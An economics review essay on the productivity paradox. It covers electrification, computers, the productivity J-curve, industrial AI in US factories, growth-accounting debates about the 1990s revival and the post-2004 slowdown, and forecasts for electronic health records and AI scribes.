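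Labour had also become much more expensive. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright think higher wages and electrification reinforced each other.

Britain provides a rough check on how much motors alone could raise productivity. By the late 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Its manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914. That improvement was less than a third of the American one. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of this time, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that motors and new layouts explain only part of the American improvement.

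### How closely computers resembled motors

David returned to the subject ten years later in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). By his count, computers provided about 0.6% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. Factories had reached a similar stage of electrification shortly after 1900, about 20 years before their productivity surged. David concluded that critics had given up on computers too early.

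He also compared the 1980s to the years when firms had motors but kept their shafts. Many companies bought personal computers and used them as terminals for their mainframes, a task that needed only a fraction of the new machines' capacity. They paid for both systems and did not redesign the work.

Triplett doubted the comparison between computers and electricity because their prices fell at such different rates. The price of computing power fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, while electricity became cheaper far more slowly. A mill beside a stream therefore had no reason to give up its water wheel, and electricity spread first to new places and uses. Computers quickly became so cheap that they replaced desk calculators and punched-card machines, and new uses came later.

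Triplett argued that firms computerise their most valuable tasks first, then add less valuable ones as computer prices fall. If so, waiting may not bring larger gains, because the largest may already have come by the time economists started looking for them.

David replied that the difference between how fast computer and electricity prices fell was smaller than Triplett thought. By one estimate, which covers software as well as hardware, the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electricity fell by 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. David also calculated that the share of factory power from one class of electric motor, which he took as a sign of unit drive, grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as computers later spread.

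The second calculation cannot be right. According to Devine's figures, those motors provided about 3% of factory power in 1899. Growth of 26.2% a year would have brought them to nearly 100% by 1914, yet all electric motors provided only 53% in 1919. Computers did spread faster than motors, as Triplett believed.

Neither point weakens David's main argument much, because cheaper computers do not reduce the cost of retraining staff or redesigning jobs. Triplett also assumes that firms can start with the most valuable uses. Factories could not, because the best use of motors required new machine tools and often a new building.

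But even a good analogy cannot show that a productivity surge will come. David thought the history of electricity was a reason not to be disappointed in 1990, but he warned against using it to predict how fast computers would spread or whether productivity would rise.

### What happened in firms that bought computers

National figures mix firms that reorganised with firms that did not, so economists turned to records of individual companies. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) studied 600 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. They subtracted from each firm's output growth the amount that growth in labour and ordinary capital should have contributed, then tested whether the remainder was larger in firms that had added more computers. They repeated the test for changes over periods of one to seven years.

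Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, but over seven years the return was two to five times as high. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think it rose because firms spent those years changing how they worked, which made the computers more useful.

A return that high can overstate what firms earned, because it counts only what they spent on computers. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computers and $4 million on training and new procedures, and the project adds $1 million a year to its output. An economist whose data cover only the computers will calculate a return of 100% a year, but the firm earned 20% on everything it spent. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, businesses almost always spend more on redesigning processes and training staff than on the new technology.

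Errors in the data could also produce part of the pattern. A firm's computer stock changes little in one year, so a mistake in counting it can easily hide the effect of the real change. Over seven years the real change is larger, so the same mistake matters less. The true return may therefore have risen less over time than the measured return did.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a wholesaler that shows how reorganisation might work. The firm installed a computer system to manage stock and then changed how it handled goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. It held much less stock of each product but used the space to offer more products, so its total stock hardly changed. Someone judging the system by total stock would have concluded that it had failed.

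### Whether better firms simply bought more computers

Well-run firms may buy more computers and also produce more for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitt partly avoid this problem by comparing how much firms improved, so a firm that was always 10% more productive than its rivals has no advantage. But if a capable new manager arrives, buys computers and also fixes the firm's other problems, the comparison will attribute all of the improvement to the computers.

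Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* that firms with more computers tended to employ more skilled workers and let staff make more decisions themselves. Computers also added more to output in firms that did these things. We would expect this pattern if firms had to reorganise to benefit from computers, but also if good managers like computers, skilled staff and delegation.

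Takeovers provide a stronger test. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that American-owned workplaces in Britain gained more productivity from computers than those owned by other multinationals. Workplaces that American companies took over showed this advantage only after the takeover. In a wider sample of European firms, the researchers linked the advantage mainly to how American companies hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

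The staff, site and local market were largely the same before and after each takeover, so these workplaces had probably not been better at using computers all along. The new owners may have picked workplaces that were about to improve, but other multinationals presumably looked for the same thing and did not get the same results. I find this the best evidence that management affects what a firm gains from computers, though it does not show how much a typical firm would gain by reorganising.

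### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the productivity figures. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when the firm pays its own staff to write new procedures, statisticians usually record only the wages.

An imaginary firm with constant prices sells $10 million of services a year, and its labour and equipment cost $10 million. In year 1 it takes a tenth of its staff and equipment off ordinary work to build a new way of handling orders, at a cost of $1 million. In year 2 everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new method adds $0.3 million to sales.

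| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.3m |
| New method, as unrecorded output | 0 | $1.0m | 0 |
| Recorded labour and capital | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Services of the method, as unrecorded input | 0 | 0 | $0.3m |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| Corrected TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In year 1 the firm seems 10% less productive, because nobody counts the method it is building as output. In year 2 it seems 3% more productive than at the start, because nobody counts the method as capital. On a graph, measured TFP dips and then rises above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J. TFP corrected for both omissions does not change. The firm made an investment that returns 30% a year, but it appears in the statistics first as a loss and then as an improvement that required no investment.

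Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed this model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that American TFP would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if official figures had counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software. If that gap had opened steadily over 45 years, official figures would have understated TFP growth by about a third of a percentage point a year.

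The estimate relies on stock market valuations to infer the size of investments that nobody had recorded. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect good procedures and trained staff. But it may also reflect a monopoly or too much optimism, so the size of the correction is less certain than its direction.

### Industrial AI in American factories

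McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in factories. They worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of output, employment and investment. The survey predates chatbots based on large language models and covered uses such as checking products with cameras, forecasting sales and predicting when machines would need maintenance. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little.

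Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences, including plant size and other digital technology.

The researchers also tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing plants that had been held back by a lack of AI skills with plants that had not. This method gave an estimated TFP loss of about 44%. They say the estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, and not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted it anyway. Even so, a plant that loses 44% of its TFP gets little more than half as much output from the same labour and equipment, and few businesses could survive that for long. The smaller figure is a better guide to a typical plant, although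 it is weaker evidence that AI caused the loss.

Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which are signs of real disruption. A factory with unfinished parts piling up between machines has actually lost output, whereas the loss in the imaginary firm above was only an error in the statistics. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute most of the dip to the disruption of adjusting.

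Older plants lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well, such as tracking problems and reviewing performance regularly. The researchers cite an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix the production line for everyone who did the same job. A new system can disrupt such a routine before providing anything as useful.

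Younger plants did better: among them, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets or offering new products also had smaller early losses.

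These gains are for businesses that survived. If some firms adopted AI, lost money and closed, the survivors' growth makes adoption look safer than it was. The researchers also do not know exactly when each plant started using AI, and their performance records end in 2022. They therefore cannot say how long recovery takes or whether the average adopter has gained overall. The first version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. The December 2025 version says only that the results are consistent with one, which fits the evidence better.

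Reverse causation seems less of a problem here than in the studies of computers. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. Larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use it, which should, if anything, have made AI's effect on productivity look better than it was.

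### What would count against the theory

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered four explanations for disappointing productivity growth: false hopes, output that the statistics miss, delay, and a few firms capturing the gains while others waste effort competing for them. They preferred delay because it means that optimism about the technology and the weak productivity figures can both be correct. This also makes delay hard to test, because anyone disappointed by a new technology can say that its gains are still to come. Supporters of nuclear power, which was once supposed to become too cheap to meter, could have made the same argument.

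If the imaginary firm's new method had proved useless, its year 1 figures would have been the same, but sales would then have returned to $10 million and stayed there. Such failures were common with computers. Triplett quotes a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion.

Researchers can check some of the theory's predictions before the curve turns up. If the theory is right, firms at the bottom of the curve will be spending money or staff time on training, new procedures or new layouts. A firm that has bought a tool and changed nothing else has no hidden investment that could raise its productivity later. This was true of the companies that replaced their drawing boards with CAD but managed design as before.

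Firms that reorganised early should also pull ahead of similar firms that did not. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found much higher returns over seven years, so if early adopters that reorganised seven years ago still had no advantage, that would be strong evidence against the theory for that technology. An analyst who then argued that the gains could take 40 years, as they did with electricity, would need to say what was still missing. With electric motors, there were good explanations for the delay, such as the lack of suitable machine tools and cheap power.

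Hidden investment slows measured productivity growth only while it takes up a rising share of output. If the imaginary firm kept a tenth of its staff on new projects every year, its measured productivity would fall only once.

In the American slowdown of 1973 to 1995, productivity growth fell by half, or 1.4 percentage points a year. For hidden investment to explain the whole drop, its share of everything the economy produced would have had to rise by about 25 percentage points over the period. The rise would have had to be even larger because earlier projects would by then have been raising measured output. Spending on computers and on adapting to them was nowhere near that large. The need to reorganise may well explain why computers did not raise productivity sooner, but something else must have caused most of the slowdown.

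A firm can test the theory on a smaller scale by giving the same tool to several similar departments and letting a random subset change their jobs and procedures. If the reorganised departments are no more productive than the others after a few years, the firm has little reason to keep waiting for gains from reorganisation.

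## How much computers added to national productivity growth

Computers were still too small a part of the economy to have ended the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, even if every firm had reorganised as soon as it bought them. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board made this case in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), using growth accounting, which divides output growth among labour, each kind of capital and TFP. Solow, whose remark made the paradox famous, had pioneered the method in 1957.

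### What one kind of capital contributes

To calculate what computers add to output growth, economists multiply computers' share of national income by the growth of the real stock of computers. If computers earn 1% of all income and the stock grows by 20% in a year, the sum is:

contribution of computers = 0.01 × 20% = 0.2 percentage points

The income share is the right weight if firms keep buying computers until one more would earn only what it costs to own. In that case, in a country whose computers earn 1% of national income, having 1% more computers raises output by about 0.01%.

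Firms do not record what their computers earn, so economists infer it from the cost of owning them. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, did this using 1997 figures for personal computers. Each year, a firm needed a return of about 4% on the money invested, lost about 30% of the machine's value to depreciation, and lost another 34% because computer prices were falling. It therefore had to earn about $680 a year from every $1,000 worth of PCs to do as well as with other equipment.

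The real stock of computer hardware measures computing power rather than the number of machines. If a new PC is twice as powerful as an old one, the old one counts as half a new one. By this measure, the stock grew by about 31% a year between 1974 and 1990. Some critics thought the figures were exaggerated because people left much of the extra power unused. Triplett replied that firms had paid for the capacity, so a price index should count it.

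### Why computers added so little before 1995

Oliner and Sichel's 1994 estimates, which Triplett reports in his review, were small.

| | 1970–1979 | 1980–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per year | 3.42% | 2.27% |
| Contribution of computers | 0.09 points | 0.21 points |
| Contribution of all information-processing equipment | 0.25 points | 0.35 points |

The last row adds telephone equipment, photocopiers and instruments to computers. In 1993 income from computers was only about 0.9% of national income, so even very fast growth in the stock of computers added little. When Oliner and Sichel counted software and computing staff as well as hardware, they got 0.40 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1993.

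Oliner and Sichel also tried assuming that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, as some studies of individual firms had suggested. This raised the estimated contribution of computers to only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points a year. To make up for the whole slowdown after 1973, computers would have had to add about 1.4 points a year, nearly seven times their original estimate for 1980 to 1992. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel wrote that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

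That settles the question about national growth, but not the complaint that companies had spent billions of dollars on computers without getting their money's worth. Growth accounting cannot test this complaint, because it assumes that computers earn the same return as other capital. If half the country's computers were useless, the method would still attribute 0.2 points of growth to computers, although they had really added 0.1. The missing 0.1 would show up as slightly lower TFP growth, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary data revision. Firms could therefore have good reason to complain even if the national figures hardly changed. Studies that compared individual firms are much better evidence.

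Estimates also depend on assumptions about disruption. Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel, assumed that installing new computers interrupts a firm's normal work. He calculated that computers had reduced output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998, but would add about half a point a year once the buying boom ended. Oliner and Sichel accepted that new computers bring start-up costs but thought he had overstated them. His model implied that the cost of training and support would fall sharply after the boom, whereas even old computer systems need constant attention.

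### Output that the statistics missed

National averages can hide large differences between industries. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, divides the American private economy into 34 sectors, eight of which owned 88% of all computer capital in 1991. The table compares growth in output per hour in these eight sectors with growth in the rest from 1990 to 1996.

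| | Heavy users of computers | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 5.7% a year | 2.6% a year |
| Outside manufacturing | 0.9% a year | 0.8% a year |

Before 1973 the heavy computer users in manufacturing had grown slightly more slowly than other manufacturers, so computers may well have helped them. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was unrelated to computer use, as we would expect if firms were simply replacing workers and other equipment with cheap computers.

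The results outside manufacturing are puzzling. Three service sectors (trade, finance and property, and a group that included health care and legal services) owned more than three-quarters of all computer capital but showed little productivity gain from it. Zvi Griliches thought the gains were probably real but missing from the statistics, because firms had put most of their computers into industries whose output nobody could measure well. In banking, an extreme case, official statisticians assumed that output grew in line with employment, so if a bank processed twice as many loans with the same staff, its recorded output per hour stayed the same.

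Triplett describes another way that statistics can miss a productivity gain. An American toy company uses computers and cheap communications to move its manufacturing to Asia and its billing to an offshore centre, keeping only a head office in the United States. Its profits rise, but the head office now produces only designs, marketing plans and coordination, the quantity of which statisticians have no good way to measure.

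He agreed that errors like these had probably hidden some of what computers contributed, but doubted they were large enough to resolve the paradox. Better measurement does not always reveal faster growth. One study of American banks found that their TFP fell during a period when official figures showed output per hour rising sharply. Counting the convenience of cash machines would add something to banks' output, though Triplett could not say how much.

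The size and timing of the errors are a bigger problem for this explanation. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Triplett attributes about 0.4 points of that to consumer services. Even if there had been no such error before 1973, 0.4 points would explain less than a third of the slowdown. Errors of this kind should also have grown gradually as services expanded, but productivity growth dropped abruptly.

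Many business economists still felt that the official figures must be wrong, because they saw so many new products. Triplett replied that they should have looked at how fast the number of products was growing, rather than at how many were new. If a tenth of an economy's 100 products are new this year, it needs 11 new ones next year to keep up the same pace, and 26 a year by the end of a decade. The average American grocery store stocked about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. The range therefore grew by about 6% a year from 1948 to 1972, but by only 3.5% a year from 1972 to 1994.

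### The revival after 1995

In the second half of the 1990s, Oliner and Sichel repeated their calculation and got a very different answer. Their estimates for nonfarm business, in percentage points a year, were:

| Source of growth in output per hour | 1991–1995 | 1996–1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour | 0.48 | 0.94 | +0.46 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
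| Workers' skills | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | +0.26 |
| TFP in everything else | 0.36 | 0.78 | +0.42 |
| Total | 1.61 | 2.66 | +1.05 |

Information technology here means computers, software and communications equipment. Using it and making computers together account for 0.72 points of the 1.05-point improvement, or about two-thirds. Computer hardware's share of income rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the growth rate of its real stock rose from 17.5% to 36% a year. Its contribution to output growth therefore rose from about a quarter of a point to 0.6 points. Oliner and Sichel had earlier used much the same method to argue that computers did not matter much, so it is unlikely that they chose it to favor the industry.

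Economists estimated productivity in computer making from prices. If the price of chips falls rapidly while chip makers pay as much as before for labour and equipment, the makers must be getting more efficient to stay in business. Prices can also fall because demand is weak, as it was in Asia in 1997 and 1998, but that should have reduced profits. At Intel, the largest chip maker, profits instead rose from 20% of sales in the early 1990s to 25% later in the decade.

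Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in chip making grew by 45% a year. Although chips made up only 0.9% of business output, that growth added about 0.4 percentage points to annual TFP growth across the business sector. A small industry usually has little effect on national productivity unless its own productivity grows very fast.

Online sales were still too small to add much to productivity growth, though the internet got much of the credit at the time. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of $135 billion for online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost, for a total saving of about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, that would have raised productivity growth by much less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

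Growth accounting is less exact than figures with two decimal places suggest. Estimates of how much computer hardware alone added to annual output growth between 1996 and 1998 ranged from 0.36 percentage points (Jorgenson and Stiroh) to 0.82 (Karl Whelan). Jorgenson and Stiroh counted housing as part of output, which made business computers a smaller part of the total. Whelan assumed that a computer stays fully useful until its owner scraps it, while Oliner and Sichel assumed that it becomes less useful with age.

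Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, also found a broad improvement, with TFP growth rising from 0.34% a year in 1973–1995 to 0.99% in 1995–1998. But they traced much of the gain to the industries that made computers and chips. Finance, property and other services had bought large amounts of information technology, yet their productivity still grew slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little sign that progress in making computers had helped the firms that used them, beyond giving them cheaper machines.

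### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more sceptical. An early version of his paper *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions* compares 1995–1999 with 1972–1995 and finds that productivity growth rose by 1.35 percentage points. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of this to the business cycle. In a boom, firms get more work from their existing staff before hiring, so output per hour rises for a while and later falls back. He traced the remaining 0.81 points entirely to factories that made durable goods, such as computers and telecommunications equipment. He found no increase in productivity growth in the other 88% of the private economy.

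If Gordon was right, most American firms had bought computers without becoming any more productive, and part of the national improvement would disappear in the next recession. Oliner and Sichel agreed with him that making computers had added roughly 0.3 points. They disagreed about how much of the rest of the improvement was temporary, which was very hard to judge during the boom. In 1999 Gordon estimated the lasting improvement at only 0.3 points, and he raised this to 0.5 when new data came out. In a later version of the paper, he accepted that investment in computers had also helped the rest of the economy, but he still found no faster TFP growth there.

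The 2001 recession in the United States soon tested the cyclical part of his argument. Output per hour rose by about 2% that year, much more than is usual in a recession, and kept growing unusually fast until about 2004. A temporary effect of the late-1990s boom should have faded or reversed well before then.

Later industry figures also count against his claim that only durable manufacturing had improved. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, report that information technology substantially raised productivity in wholesale and retail trade before 2004, partly because firms reorganised. Companies from the factory to the shop had used computers to hold less stock, waste less and employ fewer people. The evidence for finance is weaker. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that finance still lagged in 1998, and its contribution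 to TFP growth strengthened noticeably only after 2007.

On the whole, these data favour Oliner and Sichel. The improvement lasted through a recession and reached industries that used computers but didn't make them. Gordon was right that a surprisingly large part of the improvement came from the small group of firms that made computers, and his doubts about how long it would last look more justified after 2004.

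### Whether the slowdown after 2004 was real

The slowdown after 2004 revived the idea that statistics did not capture the benefits of new technology. Syverson's comparison of the missing $3 trillion with the value of free online services is strong evidence against that idea, and he added other tests in a more technical paper.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), Syverson looked at 30 countries. Productivity growth slowed in all of them except Spain, and the average fell from 2.6% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4% in 2005–2014. If statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology, the measured slowdown should have been worse in countries that used or produced more of it. He found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the size of a country's technology industries. The sample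 is small and countries differ in many other ways, but if the missing benefits were large, some relationship should have shown up.

He also considered whether firms were paying workers to make products that the firms then gave away. If so, the wages would count as national income but the free products would not count as output, so measured income should exceed measured output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap first appeared in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

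Even the largest estimate of what people gained from the internet, which rests on generous assumptions, is less than a third of the missing output. Syverson valued all the time Americans did not spend working, sleeping or on personal care, 10.8 hours a day, at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Adding this to ordinary income gave about $128,400 per person. He then took the highest figure from an earlier study, which put the benefit of the internet at 3% of such a total, or about $3,850 a year for each person with access. After subtracting the benefit people already had in 2004, he got a national total of $842 billion.

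Byrne and colleagues would leave most of this value out of productivity figures. Someone who spends an evening on Facebook is using her own time to produce something she enjoys, as she would if she watched television or played football with her children. She may be better off, but no firm has become better at turning labour and equipment into things to sell. Such benefits should still count when assessing living standards, and Byrne and colleagues accept that market productivity may have become a less reliable guide to welfare.

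They also corrected the official figures for every error they could estimate, including errors in computer prices, software, online shopping and oil from fracking. The corrections raised measured growth after 2004, but they raised it even more for 1995–2004, so the slowdown in output per hour became slightly worse. Statisticians had missed a lot in the 1990s too. For example, mobile phones entered the consumer price index only about a decade after they went on sale, when their price had fallen by around 80%.

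The shift of computer manufacturing to other countries explains part of this result. GDP counts only what a country produces. If statisticians underestimate how good an imported computer is, they record too little investment but also too few imports, and the two errors cancel out. Official figures for computer prices were somewhat less accurate after 2004 than before, but the United States was making far fewer computers, so the errors affected GDP less.

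The growing share of services does not explain the slowdown either. When Byrne and colleagues recalculated TFP growth with every industry fixed at its 1987 share of the economy, the result hardly changed. Growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries, including manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade, where statisticians measure output relatively well. Because some improvements went unrecorded, the slowdown in particular industries may have been milder than the statistics show, but taken together, these findings make it unlikely that the slowdown was an illusion.

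### Why the gains faded

Byrne and colleagues think that firms had already made the easiest improvements. A retailer that has reorganised its warehouses keeps the productivity gain, but its productivity then grows at the old rate unless it finds something else to improve. Triplett argued in 1998 that firms computerise their most valuable tasks first, and the fading of the revival fits his view.

The industries that produced information technology also added less and less to national TFP growth from about 2000. Official prices for information technology fell by about 6% a year during the boom but by only about 1% a year after 2004, though some of the difference is measurement error. Falling prices had been one of the main reasons firms bought so much of the equipment.

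The financial crisis cannot have started the slowdown, because TFP growth had already slowed between 2004 and 2007, before the recession began. John Fernald describes the slowdown as a return to normal after an exceptional decade, and TFP growth after the recession was close to its rate before 1995. Computers might still have had more to add to productivity if firms were still adapting to newer technology in areas such as health care and education, where gains could take longer to appear.

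### Falling output in factories that used computers

*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, raised doubts even about the gains of the 1990s. They used records of 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, and ranked each industry by the share of its investment that went on computers, averaged over 1977 to 2007. For each year, they then calculated how much more output per worker had grown since 1980 in industries that invested heavily in computers than in those that did not. Comparing each industry with its own starting point removes permanent differences between industries, such as oil refineries always producing more per worker than clothing factories.

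Industries whose share of computer investment was one standard deviation higher gained about 10% in output per worker every decade relative to the others, but nearly all of this gain came from the 28 industries that made computers and related electronics. Without them, the advantage reached only a few per cent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009. Computer makers also bought many computers themselves, so they probably explain part of the 5.7% growth rate for heavy users in the earlier comparison of 34 sectors.

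Spending on office computers might be a poor guide to the technology used in factories, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared 120 industries by their factories' use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, as reported in surveys from 1988 and 1993. Industries that used more of these technologies did raise their productivity faster during the 1980s and 1990s, but their lead stopped growing after 1999.

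The researchers then separated output per worker into output and employment. In the industries that used computers most, output had fallen relative to other industries, but employment had fallen even faster, so output per worker rose. For example, if an industry's output falls by 10% and its employment by 15%, each remaining worker produces about 6% more. The pattern was similar for industries that used robots and other advanced machinery.

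Acemoglu and colleagues found that both the quantity sold and revenue fell, and could not offer a simple explanation. When a technology makes production cheaper, firms can normally cut their prices and sell more, as computer makers did. If customers were unwilling to buy much more at lower prices, the industry's revenue would fall, but the quantity sold should still have risen a little. Statisticians might have missed improvements in quality, which could explain why the recorded quantity fell, but not why revenue fell too.

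The comparison cannot separate the effect of computers from other possible causes, such as import competition. If foreign rivals took customers from the industries that had invested most, output and jobs would both have fallen. Output per worker could still have risen if the least efficient factories closed first. Computers might then have helped the surviving factories or made no difference to them.

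The study covers only manufacturing, so it is not evidence against the gains in wholesale and retail trade. It also compares industries with each other, so it would show no effect if computers had raised productivity equally everywhere. But it weakens the idea that very rapid productivity gains from computers were making factory workers redundant. In the industries that used computers most, employment stopped falling relative to other manufacturing in the early 2000s, while output continued to fall.

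## Two medical forecasts checked against results

After 2004, economists thought computers might still bring gains in some areas, including health care. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005), a study from the American research institute RAND, estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, or about 4% of its health spending at the time. Supporters of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays thought it could help radiologists find up to a fifth more cancers. Researchers have since checked both forecasts against results.

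### RAND's forecast for electronic health records

The RAND team collected reports of savings from hospitals and clinics that already had electronic records, scaled them up to the whole country, and simulated adoption over 10 or 15 years. At 90% adoption, they expected greater efficiency to save about $77 billion a year, mainly through shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses, and less use of drugs and scans. Preventing harmful drug reactions would save another $4.5 billion, because the computer could warn a doctor who ordered two drugs that clash. Hospitals and doctors would spend about $7.6 billion a year on the systems during a 15-year adoption period.

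Hillestad and his colleagues wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". They assumed providers would use linked systems effectively and change how they delivered care. When a study found that electronic records had no effect or made things worse, they usually blamed poor or unfinished implementation. For example, one hospital study found that ordering drugs by computer increased medication errors, and they assumed a carefully redesigned process would prevent the increase.

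This makes the $81 billion closer to what successful hospitals might gain than to what average hospitals would. The sponsors included Cerner, which sold records software, and Hewlett-Packard. But the estimate also left out some possible benefits, such as lower malpractice costs, so it was not simply the best case.

Adoption of electronic records started low, though how low depends on the definition. Hillestad and colleagues estimated that 20% to 25% of hospitals had adopted them, including those that had signed a contract but not yet installed anything. A doctor writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2013) recalled that before the federal government intervened, fewer than one in ten hospitals and about one in six doctors outside hospitals had electronic records. In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, which offered incentives to adopt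 them.

A few years later, two other RAND researchers compared each of the forecast's assumptions with what had happened (Kellermann and Jones, 2013, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*).

| Assumption in 2005 | Situation in 2013 |
|---|---|
| 90% of providers have electronic records | 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals used at least a basic system |
| Systems exchange records | The leading vendors had not designed their systems to do so |
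| Staff use the systems effectively | Few doctors liked them, and few were easy to use |
| Providers change how they work | Most still earned a fee for each service, and many vendors designed mainly for documentation and billing |

Annual health spending had meanwhile risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. This increase is a poor test of the forecast, though critics often cite it. The $81 billion was for the end of the adoption period, and the predicted efficiency saving during that period averaged $42 billion a year. That would have been 1.5% of spending in 2013, too small to detect in a total that had grown by $800 billion for many other reasons.

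Studies of the providers that had adopted electronic records are better evidence. If slow adoption had been the only problem, these providers should already have been saving money, but Kellermann and Jones describe the research as mixed and the improvement in quality and efficiency as marginal at best. They still concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the savings should come once its conditions were met. That defence is too generous, because no result can count against the forecast if every disappointing one is blamed on poor use of the system.

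Electronic records later became common, so slow adoption can no longer explain much of the shortfall. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* describes electronic health information as ubiquitous, but reports that no study had shown an overall benefit across the industry. Many smaller studies did find on-screen prompts and guidelines useful.

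The forecast's weakest assumption was probably about what providers would do with the savings. A hospital that earns a fee for each service loses income if it sends patients home sooner or orders fewer scans. Hillestad and colleagues saw this problem. They calculated that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would get about $23 billion of the annual savings and private payers $31 billion, while hospitals and doctors paid for the systems. They also warned that providers might use the efficiencies to improve care instead of cutting costs. Subsidies helped hospitals buy the software, but hospitals still had little reason to treat patients more cheaply.

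### Doctors' time at the keyboard

RAND's cost model assumed that doctors outside hospitals would be 15% less productive for three months while they learned to use electronic records. It included no lasting loss, but the records kept taking up a great deal of doctors' time.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used the software's activity logs to measure clinicians' time in the record at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, one group of 1,809 clinicians had been spending an average of 7.4 hours in the record, including 2.7 hours writing notes. About 3.5 of those 7.4 hours fell outside scheduled hours. In NEJM Clinician's summary of the same data, primary care clinicians spent about an hour in the record per hour of care, and surgical specialists spent about 45 minutes.

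Doctors also spent time on paper records, which these logs do not measure, so computerisation did not add all of the 7.4 hours. Doctors spend some of the 7.4 hours reading test results and answering patients' messages, which is part of patient care.

AI scribes are a recent attempt to recover some of these hours. They record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note, which the doctor checks and edits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested scribes in simulated primary care visits and found that they cut documentation time by 69%, a productivity ratio of about 3.2:1. The visits as a whole did not become significantly shorter.

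Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not. Access reduced documentation time by about 16 minutes, or 10%, per eight hours of appointments. Total time in the health record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with access saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7%.

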